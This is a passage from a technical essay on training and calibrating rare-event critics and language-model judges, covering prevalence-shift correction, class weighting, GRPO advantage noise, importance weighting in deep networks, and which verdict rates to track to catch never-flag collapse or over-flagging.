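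A developer with some labelled data can estimate the correction instead of assuming it. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) adds the same constant to every log-odds score, chosen so that the average corrected probability equals the share of events in a labelled pilot sample. When events are rare, a precise estimate requires a large pilot sample. At a base rate of 2%, a pilot of 500 items contains about 10 flawed ones, give or take three.

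Without labels, a developer can estimate the new class frequencies from the model's own outputs. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, tried this on Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a given list of options. Correcting for the estimated frequencies reduced calibration error by 2.7 percentage points on financial sentiment and 1.8 on hate speech, but had no significant effect on three other datasets. Recalibrating with labels helped far more. The label-free method also cannot raise the probability of an option that the model puts at zero. The classes were not especially rare, so results could be worse for rare events.

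Both approaches need scores that mean roughly the same thing in use as in testing. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) warns that when the task changes, a language model judge can still rank answers correctly while its probabilities become unusable.

Bulgakov and Turchin instead use a second classifier to correct verdicts. A language model predicts whether a rare event will happen, the second classifier predicts whether the language model is wrong, and if so, the system reverses the verdict. They report that this substantially improved performance on test data, particularly precision. They suggest choosing the second classifier's cutoff to maximise either accuracy or savings. Savings are the safer choice, because when events are rare, a classifier that reversed every "event" verdict and kept every "no event" verdict would score well on accuracy while reproducing the never-flag policy.

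### Rare items and noisy updates

Large weights make training depend on a few items. A standard way to estimate how many equally weighted items would give the same precision is to divide the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. If 20 flawed items have a weight of 49 and 980 sound ones have a weight of 1, the estimate is about 78, compared with 1,000 if all the weights were equal. Random batches of 128 items contain between two and three flawed ones on average, and about 7% of batches contain none.

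GRPO adds to the noise. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that a single success in a group of 16, whether from sound reasoning or luck, gets an advantage of about 3.87, compared with 1 when half the group succeeds. Clipping does little to limit this, because it applies to the change in an output's probability, not to the advantage. With a class weight of 49 as well, one lucky flag could dominate a batch. Checking a critic's reasons would help, since a lucky verdict would then lose some of its reward.

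Class averages have the same weakness. If a critic flags 1% of the time, about four in five batches of 128 would contain no flawed item with mixed verdicts, and in most of the others a single flawed item would supply half the update. Sampling equal numbers from each class makes the updates steadier but can't add variety if only 20 flawed items exist.

### Do weights still work in large networks?

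Class weights can also have too little effect. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that class weights affected deep networks early in training but had less and less effect once a network could separate the training data. A network that gets every training item right has little left for the class weights to change. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, and batch normalisation both restored some of the effect. They considered this an awkward solution because nobody knows how much regularisation would produce the intended weighting.

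Later work largely explains the finding without overturning it. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave it a theoretical basis. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, showed why the early effect of weighting can still be useful. They trained a small network on images of four handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of the others. Without weights, the network separated the two common digits by step 40 but took until step 183 to separate the two rare ones. With weights, it separated all four by about step 70.

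In the simplified model, learning a distinction between rare classes takes √R times as long as learning one between common classes, where R is how many times more frequent the common classes are. At R = 49, it takes seven times as long. Weighting each class by the inverse square root of its frequency removes this delay but doesn't change the final solution.

For critics trained by reinforcement learning, it may be enough for the weights to have an effect early in training. The collapses described earlier often happened within 10 to 30 updates, long before a model could have fitted every training item. Weights that keep both verdicts in use through that period give the critic time to learn. If some items remain ambiguous, the weights continue to matter because they determine which verdict receives more reward on those items. These are inferences, since the experiments on importance weighting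 used supervised training.

The objection is stronger for a large supervised judge that sees a small dataset many times. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies one alternative, retraining only the last layer, where weights can still change the result. It also cites work in which discarding some of the common class improved accuracy on the class where accuracy was lowest.

### Over-flagging and what to track

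All these methods can turn a model that never flags into one that flags too often. Standard GRPO did this with Qwen2-7B on balanced data, and even the critic trained with Tian and colleagues' full method wrongly flagged 28.8% of correct solutions. At a base rate of 2%, only about 6% of that critic's flags would be correct. Giving the two classes equal total weight is reasonable for learning to tell items apart, but at that base rate it treats one missed flaw as equal to 49 false alarms. A developer who disagrees with that ratio can change the cutoff after training or choose a smaller weight.

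The average reward cannot reveal either problem, so developers need to track how often the model gives each verdict and how accurate it is on each class. They should measure both on a fixed held-out set, because the mix of training items can change. If that set has only 20 flawed items, a catch rate of 80% has a standard error of 9 percentage points. With 100 flawed items, the standard error falls to 4 points. The share of training groups with unanimous verdicts shows how much the model can still learn.

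| What changes during training | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Fewer flags, lower accuracy on flawed items, higher reward | Drift toward never-flag |
| More flags, lower accuracy on sound items | Over-flagging |
| More unanimous groups, higher accuracy on both classes | Normal learning |
| More unanimous groups, accuracy on one class near zero | Collapse that training may not reverse |

Unanimous groups are also common in healthy training. A critic that is right 95% of the time on every item gives eight right verdicts in 66% of groups of eight. The warning sign is groups that are unanimously wrong, so developers should count these groups separately for flawed and sound items.

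Developers should also act early, because groups with both verdicts become scarce once flags are rare. Some training methods hide this decline. Tao and colleagues, for example, fill each update only with groups whose rewards differ, so a developer using that method has to count the unanimous groups before discarding them to see the decline.
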